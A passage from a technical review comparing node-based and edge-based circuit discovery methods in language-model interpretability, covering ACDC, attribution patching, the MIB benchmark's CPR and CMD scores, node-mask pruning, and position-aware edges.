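| SP (searches nodes) | 1.00, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.80 |
| HISP (searches nodes) | 0.91, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.58 |

SP separated the circuit's nodes from the others perfectly in both models, yet its edges scored only about 0.8.

### Turning a list of nodes into a list of edges

SP lost those points in the conversion from nodes to edges. To grade a node search on edges, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge that joins two selected nodes. If $s(u)$ is the score of node $u$, this amounts to giving each edge the score

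$$s(u \to v) = \min\big(s(u), s(v)\big)$$

Miller and colleagues point out that if edges are ranked by the importance of the nodes they connect, an edge between two important nodes always ranks high, even if it does nothing. For example, a chain of four components in which each feeds only the next has three real edges, but connecting every pair of components gives six.

X-Proportion has an edge of this kind. The model's first attention layer and second MLP block are idle, which leaves the input, the first MLP block, one attention head and the output. The direct edge from the input to the head carries only token positions, so it isn't needed under resampling. The information about which characters are "x" must reach the head through the MLP block, so the input, the MLP block and the head are all essential. Keeping all three nodes also keeps the direct edge, so no ranking of nodes can recover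 this circuit's edges exactly.

The direct edge is needed under zero ablation, which Conmy and colleagues used throughout to define the correct edges. When they searched with corrupted values instead of zeros, ACDC's edge score fell from 1.00 to 0.68 on X-Proportion and to 0.20 on Reverse.

Miller and colleagues showed that the mismatch explained these failures. They took the edges needed under resampling as the correct answer and rewrote SP and HISP to score edges directly. ACDC, SP and HISP, though quite different methods, all recovered both circuits perfectly. They also built a node version of ACDC to compare the three methods at both levels. On X-Proportion, the node versions can't reach a perfect score if their edges come from joining the selected nodes. Both models are too small to show which of the three edge methods would do best on a harder problem.

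### Circuits that researchers traced by hand

Conmy and colleagues ran the same comparison on trained models, using circuits found by hand in earlier work as the reference. The next table gives the AUC for ablation with corrupted values, using KL divergence as the metric.

| Task | ACDC: nodes, edges | SP: nodes, edges | HISP: nodes, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.88, 0.81 |
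| Greater-than | 0.89, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.69 |
| IOI | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.67, 0.79 |

ACDC ranks first in every row, even when only its nodes are scored. This is weak evidence for searching edges rather than nodes, since the three methods also differ in whether they run real ablations, train masks or use gradients. The ranking also depends on the metric the searches use. With each task's own metric instead of KL divergence, ACDC's edge score on greater-than dropped to 0.46, while SP's stayed at 0.81.

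Conmy and colleagues describe the node and edge results as broadly similar, but this grading could hardly have detected the conversion problem. Joining all 26 heads of the IOI circuit to each other and to the MLP blocks, the embedding and the logits gives about 1,800 edges, while the reference circuit has 1,041. The roughly 800 wrong edges are only about 2.5% of all the edges outside the reference circuit, so a search that found exactly the right nodes could still score about 0.97 on edges. In the tiny compiled models, a few wrong edges are a large share of the total.

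The reference circuit also came from groups of nodes. Wang and colleagues described which groups of heads influence which others, and Conmy and colleagues turned this into a list of edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next. Some of those connections may not matter in the model, and a search that correctly leaves them out gets a lower score.

### A circuit planted by training

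Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench in 2024, a set of models meant to combine known circuits with trained weights. They train each network by swapping activations between inputs and pushing it to respond as a chosen program would. They also penalise any effect on the output from components outside the planned circuit. Mueller and colleagues used this method for MIB to train a model with six layers and four heads per layer on a simplified version of the IOI circuit, which took 70 hours on one H100.

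Attribution patching scored an AUC of 0.30 on this model's edges when it ranked nodes and 0.73 when it ranked edges. Integrated gradients scored 0.62 with nodes and 0.71 with edges. A variant that ranks edges and blends the activations at each layer, instead of only the embeddings, scored highest at 0.81.

The node method's score of 0.30 is hard to interpret. Random scores got 0.44, so the node method did worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.70. Ablating each edge individually did even worse, at 0.28. Scores this far below chance suggest that the ranking carries information about the circuit, but in reverse. One possible cause is the treatment of positive and negative effects, which would have little to do with the choice between nodes and edges. The comparison with integrated gradients is easier to trust, and the edge methods lead there by 0.09 to 0.19.

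### How MIB measures a circuit

For ordinary trained models, no one has a reliable list of the correct edges. MIB therefore tests whether circuits reproduce behaviour. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, on four tasks:

- IOI;
- arithmetic, with sums and differences of numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions (MCQA) whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" followed by four colours;
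- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part.

Mueller and colleagues leave out model-task pairs where the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so they include it only for IOI.

A search method can produce circuits of any size, depending on how many components one keeps. MIB scores the whole range. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's edges, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. The two scores are

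$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly, and it can exceed 1. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, so 0 is best. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does will therefore have a better CPR but a worse CMD. Mueller and colleagues keep the components with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

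In practice they measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and draw straight lines between them. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include every edge gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the line rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%. Random circuits score close to this. Other patterns give a sense of the scale:

| Faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 between | CMD |
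|---|---|
| 20% and 50% of the edges | 0.35 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.15 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.015 |

The last row also shows that a method could fail completely at every circuit size up to 1% of edges and still get an almost perfect CMD. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, and circuits that people try to interpret are often smaller than that. MIB is therefore much more informative about medium-sized circuits than about the sparsest ones.

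### Node and edge scores on the same tasks

The table compares node and edge attribution patching, first with plain gradients and then with integrated gradients (IG). Each cell gives the node score, then the edge score. All searches and tests use values from corrupted prompts, and IG for edges blends embeddings.

| Task | Model | CMD, plain | CMD, IG | CPR, plain | CPR, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
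| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.38, 0.03 | 0.27, 0.03 | 0.28, 1.20 | 0.76, 1.85 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.33, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.26 | 0.29, 1.63 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.37, 0.06 | 0.26, 0.04 | 0.30, 1.29 | 1.52, 3.20 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.29, 0.01 | 0.19, 0.01 | 0.26, 0.85 | 0.42, 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.28, 0.01 | 0.18, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.55 | 0.39, 0.99 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 | 0.30, 0.07 | 0.18, 0.08 | 0.38, 0.85 | 0.77, 1.16 |
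| MCQA | Gemma-2 | 0.35, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.06 | 1.47, 1.49 | 1.71, 1.64 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 | 0.32, 0.09 | 0.33, 0.14 | 1.69, 1.00 | 1.87, 1.05 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.33, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.04 | 1.01, 1.08 | 1.53, 1.53 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.69, 0.11 | 0.67, 0.11 | 0.26, 0.80 | 0.26, 1.04 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.69, 0.18 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.82 | 0.26, 0.98 |

Edge circuits score better than node circuits on CMD in all 22 comparisons. Integrated gradients improve the node method on most tasks, but its score never comes within 0.1 of the edge method's. On ARC with Llama-3.1, the node circuits are barely better than random ones.

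The results for CPR are less uniform. Edge circuits score higher in 17 of the 22 comparisons, node circuits score higher in four, and one is a tie. One of the four means little because both scores are close to random (Qwen-2.5 on IOI with plain gradients). The other three are on multiple-choice questions, where node circuits for Llama-3.1 score 1.87 against 1.05 for edge circuits. The gap is about as large on a separate private test set.

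A CPR of 1.87 means that, averaged over all sizes, these circuits favour the right answer nearly twice as strongly as the full model does. This could help someone find the parts that promote an answer. It doesn't show that the circuits describe the model better, because the model also contains parts that work against the answer. On the same task and model, the node method scores worse on CMD, where lower is better, with 0.33 against the edge method's 0.14.

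Mueller and colleagues don't explain why nodes do well here. It may be because their node method scores each dimension of a component's output vector separately, so it can keep the dimensions that support the right answer and drop those that oppose it. An edge in this benchmark carries either the whole vector or none of it.

### When an edge search loses to a node search

Edge circuits are better than node circuits when the same scoring method is used to find both, but not always when the methods differ. Ablating every edge individually gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small on IOI. For Qwen-2.5 on the same task, it gave 0.49, worse than the 0.33 from plain attribution patching on nodes. It was also worse than the node method for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, with a CMD of 0.36 compared with 0.30.

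Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for these weak results. The ablations were so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are ablated at once. Information flow routes, another edge method, uses no ablation. It keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. Its CMD was worse than that of plain node attribution patching on 9 of the 11 pairs.

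The replacement value can matter almost as much as the level. For GPT-2 small on IOI, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with values from corrupted prompts and 0.29 with average values (lower is better). The latter is slightly worse than the 0.27 scored by the node method with integrated gradients. MIB tests every circuit with values from corrupted prompts, so searching with averages selects for a somewhat different circuit from the one the test requires, as in X-Proportion.

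### Does the size measure favour edges?

To put node and edge circuits on one scale, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If the circuit keeps only some dimensions of a node's output, each of its edges counts in proportion:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u \to v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

where $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in the output of $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions in the circuit. A node with half its dimensions and 100 outgoing edges adds 50 to the size.

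Under this rule, including a whole node adds many edges to a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the embedding has 445 outgoing edges, or 1.4% of the graph, so any circuit that contains it would be too large for the four smallest sizes. A circuit without the embedding receives no information about the clean prompt. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by always running the node method on single dimensions. They still consider the number of edges counted for each node the likely reason for the poor node scores.

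The rule clearly overcounts edges when a circuit is made of whole nodes. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, together with the embedding and all the MLP blocks, have about 6,500 outgoing edges, or 20% of the graph. But around 4,800 of those edges lead to heads outside the circuit, which send out their replacement values whatever they receive, so these edges have no effect on the result. Counting only the edges between components in the circuit gives about 1,800, or 5% of the graph, and the circuit behaves exactly the same.

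The overcount of edges is probably smaller for the circuits that MIB tests. A component that keeps even a few of its dimensions still uses everything it receives, so fewer edges are idle. Mueller and colleagues don't report the node results with idle edges removed, so it's hard to say how much of the gap would remain.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because MIB ran the node method on single dimensions. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, the heads and the MLP blocks) with 768 dimensions each, so the node method chooses among about 120,000 units, while the edge method chooses among 32,491. The methods therefore differ both in whether a circuit can separate a component's connections and in whether it can divide the component's output. MIB's results don't show how well the node method would have done with whole heads and MLP blocks.

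Another reasonable measure of a circuit's size, besides its edge count, is the number of bits needed to write it down. A list of 26 out of 144 heads takes about 95 bits, while an arbitrary list of 1,041 edges in GPT-2 small takes about 6,600. The node circuit is therefore far smaller for a researcher who wants a short list of components to inspect, though it doesn't show which of those components communicate. MIB's measure better suits someone who wants to rule out as many connections as possible.

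### Choosing edges more carefully

MIB was the basis of a competition at BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on analysing language models. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), kept the edge scores from EAP-IG and tried to build better circuits from them. It includes no node circuits, but it helps show what limits the edge methods.

They made three changes:

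- **Dropping unstable edges.** They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data and removed edges whose average score was not clearly positive or negative. For GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of the edges with a non-negligible average score changed sign between samples.
- **Reserving places for positive edges.** Choosing edges by absolute score can bring in too many that work against the answer. They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute score.
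- **Optimising the whole selection.** They replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of constraints.

In its basic form, the last method solves

$$\max \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

where $a(e)$ is the score of edge $e$, $x_e$ is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if not, and $k$ is here the maximum number of edges. Further constraints require every component in the circuit to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, apart from the input and the output.

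The entry covered six model-task pairs across the three smaller models. The researchers combined the optimiser with the reserved places for CMD and with the removal of unstable edges for CPR. Each combination beat the greedy search on four of the six pairs and lost on two.

| Task | Model | CMD: greedy, new | CPR: greedy, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.031, 0.029 | 2.49, 2.51 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.037, 0.037 | 2.27, 2.51 |
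| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.066, 0.076 | 5.62, 5.45 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 | 0.185, 0.182 | 1.06, 1.09 |
| MCQA | Gemma-2 | 0.088, 0.091 | 1.88, 1.91 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.046, 0.045 | 1.91, 1.89 |

The changes in CMD are at most 0.01, smaller than the gaps of 0.10 to 0.58 between node and edge circuits in MIB. These changes are also smaller than some differences between the two studies. For Gemma-2 on IOI, the greedy baseline has a CPR of 5.62, whereas Mueller and colleagues report 3.20 for the same scoring method, possibly because they generally kept the highest-scoring edges without a greedy search.

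Individual changes sometimes made results worse. On the validation data for Qwen-2.5 and IOI, removing unstable edges raised CMD from 0.03 to 0.28, although it improved CPR. The best share of reserved places also varied between tasks, so Nikankin and colleagues had to tune it for each one.

In early experiments, the optimiser found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' real importance closely enough for a better selection to help much. The optimiser also slows down as the number of edges grows, so they left out Llama-3.1.

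## Is it better to divide nodes more finely or to cut edges?

Dividing nodes more finely shows which parts of a component a behaviour depends on, while cutting edges shows which components pass information to each other. Training masks on neurons takes less memory than training masks on edges, and a researcher can look for edges afterwards among the nodes that remain. Searching over finer nodes and the edges between them at the same time is impractical because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. The table gives the size of each search in GPT-2 small.

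| What the search chooses from | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 |
| Edges between heads and MLP blocks | 32,491 |
| Blocks, heads and neurons | about 55,000 |
| Edges between heads and MLP blocks, separately at each of 13 tokens | about 460,000 |
| Edges between MLP neurons in different layers | about 620 million |

With tens of thousands of masks, a search can cover either all the edges between whole components or all the neurons without their connections. MIB's node method split each component's output into single dimensions and still produced less faithful circuits than the edge methods. But MIB's measure of circuit size probably favoured edges, and output dimensions may be a poor way to divide a component.

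### Masks from whole blocks to single neurons

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains masks at several levels in one run. Each layer of GPT-2 small gets a mask for its attention block, one for its MLP block and one for each of its 12 heads. It also gets a mask for every "neuron", which here means a single number in an activation vector. There are 768 of these in the attention block, 3,072 in the MLP's hidden layer and 768 in the MLP's output. This makes 4,622 masks per layer and 55,464 in the whole model, one fewer than the paper reports.

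Training runs the corrupted prompt alongside the clean one. At each node $i$, a mask $m_i$ blends the clean and corrupted values, just as Edge Pruning's masks do at each edge. The "clean" value already reflects any mixing in earlier layers, while the corrupted run has no masks. The masks are again random draws, and training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\big[D_{KL} + \max(0,\; c - \Delta)\big] + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i > 0)$$

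Here $D_{KL}$ compares the circuit with the full model, $\Delta$ is the circuit's logit difference, $c$ is a margin that $\Delta$ should reach, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours small circuits. Haider and colleagues rescale the size penalty at each level because the 24 block masks would otherwise contribute little to it compared with the more than 55,000 neuron masks. After training, a node stays in the circuit if its mask is more likely than not to be above 0. Removing a block also removes every head and neuron inside it.

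### Results on GPT-2 small

The next table compares these circuits with those from Edge Pruning on IOI, the pronoun task and greater-than. Accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit scores the right answer higher than the wrong one. The edge figures for node masks treat all remaining components as connected to each other.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
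|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| IOI | Node masks | 76% | 50% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Pronouns | Node masks | 78% | 75% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 75% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Greater-than | Node masks | 94% | 50% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

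Node masks did best on the greater-than task. They left nine heads and parts of six MLP blocks, with fewer edges than the Edge Pruning circuit and almost the same KL divergence. On the other two tasks, the node circuits had fewer components, but the Edge Pruning circuits had fewer edges and matched the full model much more closely.

That count also favours node masks. When Haider and colleagues convert an edge circuit into a list of nodes, they count a component as removed only if it has no remaining edges or is a head that has lost its value input. A head with one weak edge therefore counts as much as a head with a hundred. On IOI, Edge Pruning kept 82 heads and all 12 MLP blocks but only about 1,700 edges. The node circuit has 34 heads and 6 MLP blocks, with up to 2,000 edges among them, so its components may be more densely connected.

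Converting edges into nodes can also damage a circuit. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) converted ACDC's edges into a fixed number of nodes for IOI in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit recovered 21% of the behaviour, compared with 100% for a circuit of the same size from EAP. They attribute the gap to the conversion rather than to ACDC's search.

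Haider and colleagues also report that node masks removed at least 60 percentage points more neurons than any earlier method they tested. The difference mostly reflects what each method can remove. Edge Pruning and EAP have no neuron masks, so they can remove a neuron only by removing its whole component. DiscoGP masks individual weights, but a neuron stays active unless all its incoming weights are removed.

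The training objective may explain part of the difference in KL divergence. Its margin term pushes the circuit to favour the right name by a fixed margin, even if the full model favours it by less. On IOI, the node circuit has a logit difference of 5.0, compared with 3.6 for the Edge Pruning circuit. GPT-2 small itself had a logit difference of 3.56 in the original IOI study, which used different prompts.

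### Time and memory

| Method | Peak memory (MB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks | 6,270 | 350 |
| DiscoGP | 17,633 | 2,926 |
| Edge Pruning | 33,354 | 2,756 |
| EAP | 72,794 | 21 |

Node masks took an eighth of the time and a fifth of the memory that Edge Pruning did. They need less memory because a masked node sends the same mixed value to every later component, so the model can keep adding outputs to a single residual stream. With edge masks, each component receives its own mixture, so Edge Pruning has to store up to 157 vectors per token in GPT-2 small instead of one.

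Haider and colleagues measured EAP's memory use with the whole dataset loaded as one batch. EAP's scores are averages over examples, so a program can instead process a few examples at a time and add up the results. If the run used 200 examples and memory grows in proportion to batch size, batches of 16 would need about 6 GB, roughly the same as node masks. The times aren't fully comparable either, because EAP's run needed a larger graphics processor than the 40 GB model used for node masks. EAP was still much faster, but its IOI circuit didn't rank the right name above the wrong one on any test prompt.

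The low memory use let Haider and colleagues search Llama 3.1 8B on one 40 GB graphics processor, while Edge Pruning needed 32 larger ones for a 13-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the IOI circuit keeps 92 of 1,024 heads and parts of 23 of the 32 MLP blocks, and the pronoun circuit keeps 56 heads and parts of 19 blocks. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, five runs from different random starting points gave very similar IOI circuits. The researchers didn't run an edge search on either model, so these results show that node masks scale well but not that they find better circuits than edge masks.

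Using masks at several levels doesn't guarantee a fine-grained circuit. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, the search kept all 25 heads in each of four layers and no heads elsewhere. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. But the circuit kept at least 97% of the attention neurons in those four layers, so the search did little more than select whole attention layers.

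### Which nodes communicate?

Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't show which nodes exchange information, or in which direction. In their analysis of IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, for example, they examined where the 58 remaining heads attend and how each one directly affects the logits. They call a head an "S-inhibitor" if it attends to the repeated name and directly lowers that name's logit. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small instead change where the name movers attend. Testing whether Llama's heads do the same would require cutting the edges from them to the queries of the name-copying heads.

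The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also leaves out parts of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. It contains no heads from layer 8, which has two of the four S-inhibition heads, or from layers 2 and 4, which have the previous-token heads. It still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 96% of prompts, so the remaining routes seem to be enough.

One way to recover the connections is to search for edges after choosing the nodes. Haider and colleagues did this for two tasks, starting from slightly different node circuits from those above:

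| Task | Stage | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Nodes only | 93.4% | 0.644 | 98.4% |
| IOI | Nodes, then edges | 97.1% | 0.626 | 96.1% |
| Pronouns | Nodes only | 95.2% | 0.351 | 93.4% |
| Pronouns | Nodes, then edges | 98.8% | 0.371 | 97.6% |

The edge stage removed more than half of the remaining edges on IOI and three-quarters on the pronoun task, and KL divergence changed little. It needed 1.3 GB more memory than the node stage for IOI and slightly less for pronouns. The paper claims better edge compression than earlier methods, but its figures only partly support this. On the pronoun task, Edge Pruning alone removed 98.9% of the edges with a KL divergence of 0.070. On IOI, the two-stage search removed more edges than Edge Pruning but fewer than DiscoGP, which uses zero ablation.

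Choosing nodes first also risks discarding a component whose effects along different routes cancel out, and the later edge search can't bring it back.

### What counts as a neuron?

Seth and colleagues compared whole components with neurons on IOI in Llama 3.2 1B. They scored both with gradients and removed the lowest-scoring 30% of units each time. They then tested the circuits twice, replacing the values outside the circuit with corrupted values in one test and zeros in the other. In both tests, a score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's behaviour.

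| Nodes | Scoring method | Corrupted values | Zeros | Discovery time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP | 0.958 | 0.215 | 82 |
| Neurons | EAP | 0.893 | −0.350 | 77 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.346 | 140 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.241 | 147 |

Scoring neurons took about as long as scoring whole components, because the same backward pass supplies both sets of gradients. Scoring neurons didn't improve the circuits. With plain EAP, the neuron circuit scored the wrong name above the correct one when everything outside it was set to zero. The circuits kept 70% of the units and the experiment used a single random seed, so it provides little evidence about sparse circuits.

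The researchers counted 1,179,648 neurons in this model. That total matches 2,048 output dimensions for each of the 512 heads, plus 8,192 hidden neurons in each of the 16 MLP blocks. If they counted this way, almost nine-tenths of the "neurons" are dimensions of head outputs. Haider and colleagues count only 2,048 attention neurons per layer in the same model, or 32,768 in total, so the share of neurons that a method removes is not comparable between the two papers.

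Finer scores are useful for interventions on single neurons, but a faithful circuit may not show which units can be removed. Seth and colleagues used each of ten scoring methods to delete 30% of the units in Llama 3.2 3B, then tested the smaller models on yes-or-no reading questions. Deletion guided by EAP-IG scores preserved 57% of the original accuracy, barely more than random deletion at 52%, while another circuit method preserved 99%. Across the ten methods, those that were more faithful under patching tended to leave lower accuracy after deletion (rank correlation −0.78). These results cover only one model and one task, but they are a reason to test a deletion directly.

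How an MLP block is divided can matter far more than these differences in counting. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares circuits built from the hidden neurons of MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B with circuits built from the blocks' output dimensions. On subject–verb agreement, the hidden-neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The likely reason is that each hidden neuron, unlike an output dimension, has its own activation function, which encourages useful features to align with individual neurons.

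The results of Haider and colleagues fit this explanation. On all three GPT-2 tasks, their masks removed a larger share of hidden neurons than of MLP output dimensions, for example 74% and 60% on IOI. The same explanation may help account for MIB's poor node scores, since MIB's node method worked on output dimensions. Comparing edges with hidden neurons could give a different result.

With RelP scores, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 such neurons at each token position. The number is small partly because the graph's nodes are only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep working as usual. An edge between neurons at different positions must pass through at least one head, and the graph doesn't show which. Edges between heads and MLP blocks would show this, but not which neurons inside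 the blocks are involved.

### Learned features and attribution graphs

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector $x$ in terms of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time:

$$f = g\big(W(x-b_0)+b_1\big), \qquad x = \hat x(f) + \text{error}$$

The function $g$ sets most features to zero, and $\hat x(f)$ is the vector reconstructed from the rest. Marks and colleagues (2025) use these features as the nodes of their sparse feature circuits, and they score both nodes and edges with gradients.

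Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a different kind of learned feature. A cross-layer transcoder learns sparse features that replace the MLP blocks, and each feature can contribute to several later layers. The researchers then fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values for one prompt. This makes one feature's direct effect on another's input linear, so they can calculate the edge between the two features without an ablation. The graph describes only that prompt, and because the attention weights are fixed, it does not explain why a head attends where it does.

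Both approaches require training features before the circuit search, and the features reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. The reconstruction error can become part of the circuit. In its subject–verb agreement tests, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* allowed an autoencoder's error term to count as a node, although the term has no interpretation.

The benefit of autoencoder features over ordinary neurons depends on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, feature circuits were still somewhat smaller than circuits of hidden neurons, but the difference disappeared with RelP. These results are only about the circuits' size and faithfulness, and features could still be easier to interpret than neurons.

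The paper also repeats an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did with an attribution graph. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons had scores above the threshold. The researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match those in the attribution graph, even though the model and the type of node are different.

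They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The top prediction changed for five of the six groups, all except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

A graph of heads and MLP blocks would miss much of this, because it treats each MLP block as one node and the block in layer 21 contains neurons from three of the groups ("state", "Texas" and "say a capital"). But the finer graph took manual work, since the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the high-scoring neurons by hand. They also intervened only on the groups, not on the edges between them, so the evidence for those edges comes from gradient scores.

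### Edges at each token position

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) leaves heads and MLP blocks whole and divides the edges by token position. In its graph, each component appears once per token. Ordinary edges connect components at the same position, and additional edges represent what a head at one position receives from an earlier position through its queries, keys and values.

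To score one of these additional edges, they replace a single query, key or value and recalculate the head's output exactly. They then use the gradient to score the change in that output, as in ordinary attribution patching of a node.

A prompt of $T$ tokens gives each head $3T(T+1)/2$ of these edges. With a 13-token prompt, GPT-2 small has about 39,000 of them across all its heads, compared with about 420,000 edges within positions. But the number of these edges grows with the square of the prompt's length, and they become the majority at about 150 tokens.

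Ordinary EAP adds up an edge's scores over all positions, which can hide important edges in two ways. Scores can cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0. An edge that scores 2 at a single position also ranks below one that scores only 0.2 at each of 13 positions, which total 2.6. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small by changing how they combined the scores. Avoiding cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of the data changed only 3.9%. Correcting for the second problem changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different samples.

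They also compared the circuits by how often they gave the same top prediction as the full model. The tasks were IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and IOI and a gender-bias test in Llama 3 8B. In all four cases, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges. Part of the reduction comes from how they count edges. A circuit without positions includes each edge at every token, so 100 edges become 1,300 on a 13-token prompt. But for greater-than, they report a reduction of orders of magnitude, more than this counting alone would produce.

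Position-aware edges can show that a head does different jobs at different tokens, like head 1.4 in the Python documentation task, but the positions have to mean the same thing in every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is one word, but another prompt might use "Black Plague" instead. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. They add up the scores within each span, average them over the prompts, and build the circuit from spans instead of tokens.

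A language model can write the schema and apply it, but the result depends on how it divides the text. For the greater-than task, a schema written without information about GPT-2's computation put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When also given a gradient-based measure of which tokens mattered, the language model separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-designed schema did. The resulting circuits were more faithful at small sizes. The method still can't combine prompts whose spans come in different orders, which limits its use on ordinary text.

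## Does a circuit's score depend on whether the test keeps nodes or edges?

Yes, and the difference can be very large. In one study of Pythia-1.4b, a set of edges gave an accuracy of 0.12 when the test kept only those edges clean, but about 0.97 when it kept every output of the same components clean. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, however, keeping only the selected edges gives the higher score. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which connections the test left intact.

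### Two tests for one list of edges

Suppose a search returns a list of edges $C$. The edge-level test keeps clean values on those edges only. The node-level test first collects every component that sends at least one of them,

$$V_C = \{u : (u \to v) \in C \text{ for some } v\}$$

and then keeps everything these components send:

$$x_v = \sum_{u \in V_C} z_u + \sum_{u \notin V_C} \tilde z_u$$

Makou and colleagues call this "source-level" evaluation. One selected edge is enough to keep all of a component's outgoing edges. Many of these extra edges have no effect, because they lead to components whose outputs the test replaces. The ones that matter lead to the logits or to another component in $V_C$. If a circuit already includes all the edges that matter, the two tests give the same result.

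If a circuit leaves out some of the edges between its nodes, its node-level score can be higher or lower than its edge-level score. In the table, component $a$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The circuit keeps the edges $a \to y$ and $b \to y$ but leaves out $a \to b$.

| Network | Full model | Edge-level test | Node-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating routes: $y = a + b$, $b = 3a$ | 4 | 1 (25%) | 4 (100%) |
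| Opposed routes: $y = 2a + b$, $b = -1.5a$ | 0.5 | 2 (400%) | 0.5 (100%) |

The node-level test puts the missing edge back in both networks, so neither node-level score reveals that the circuit lacks it.

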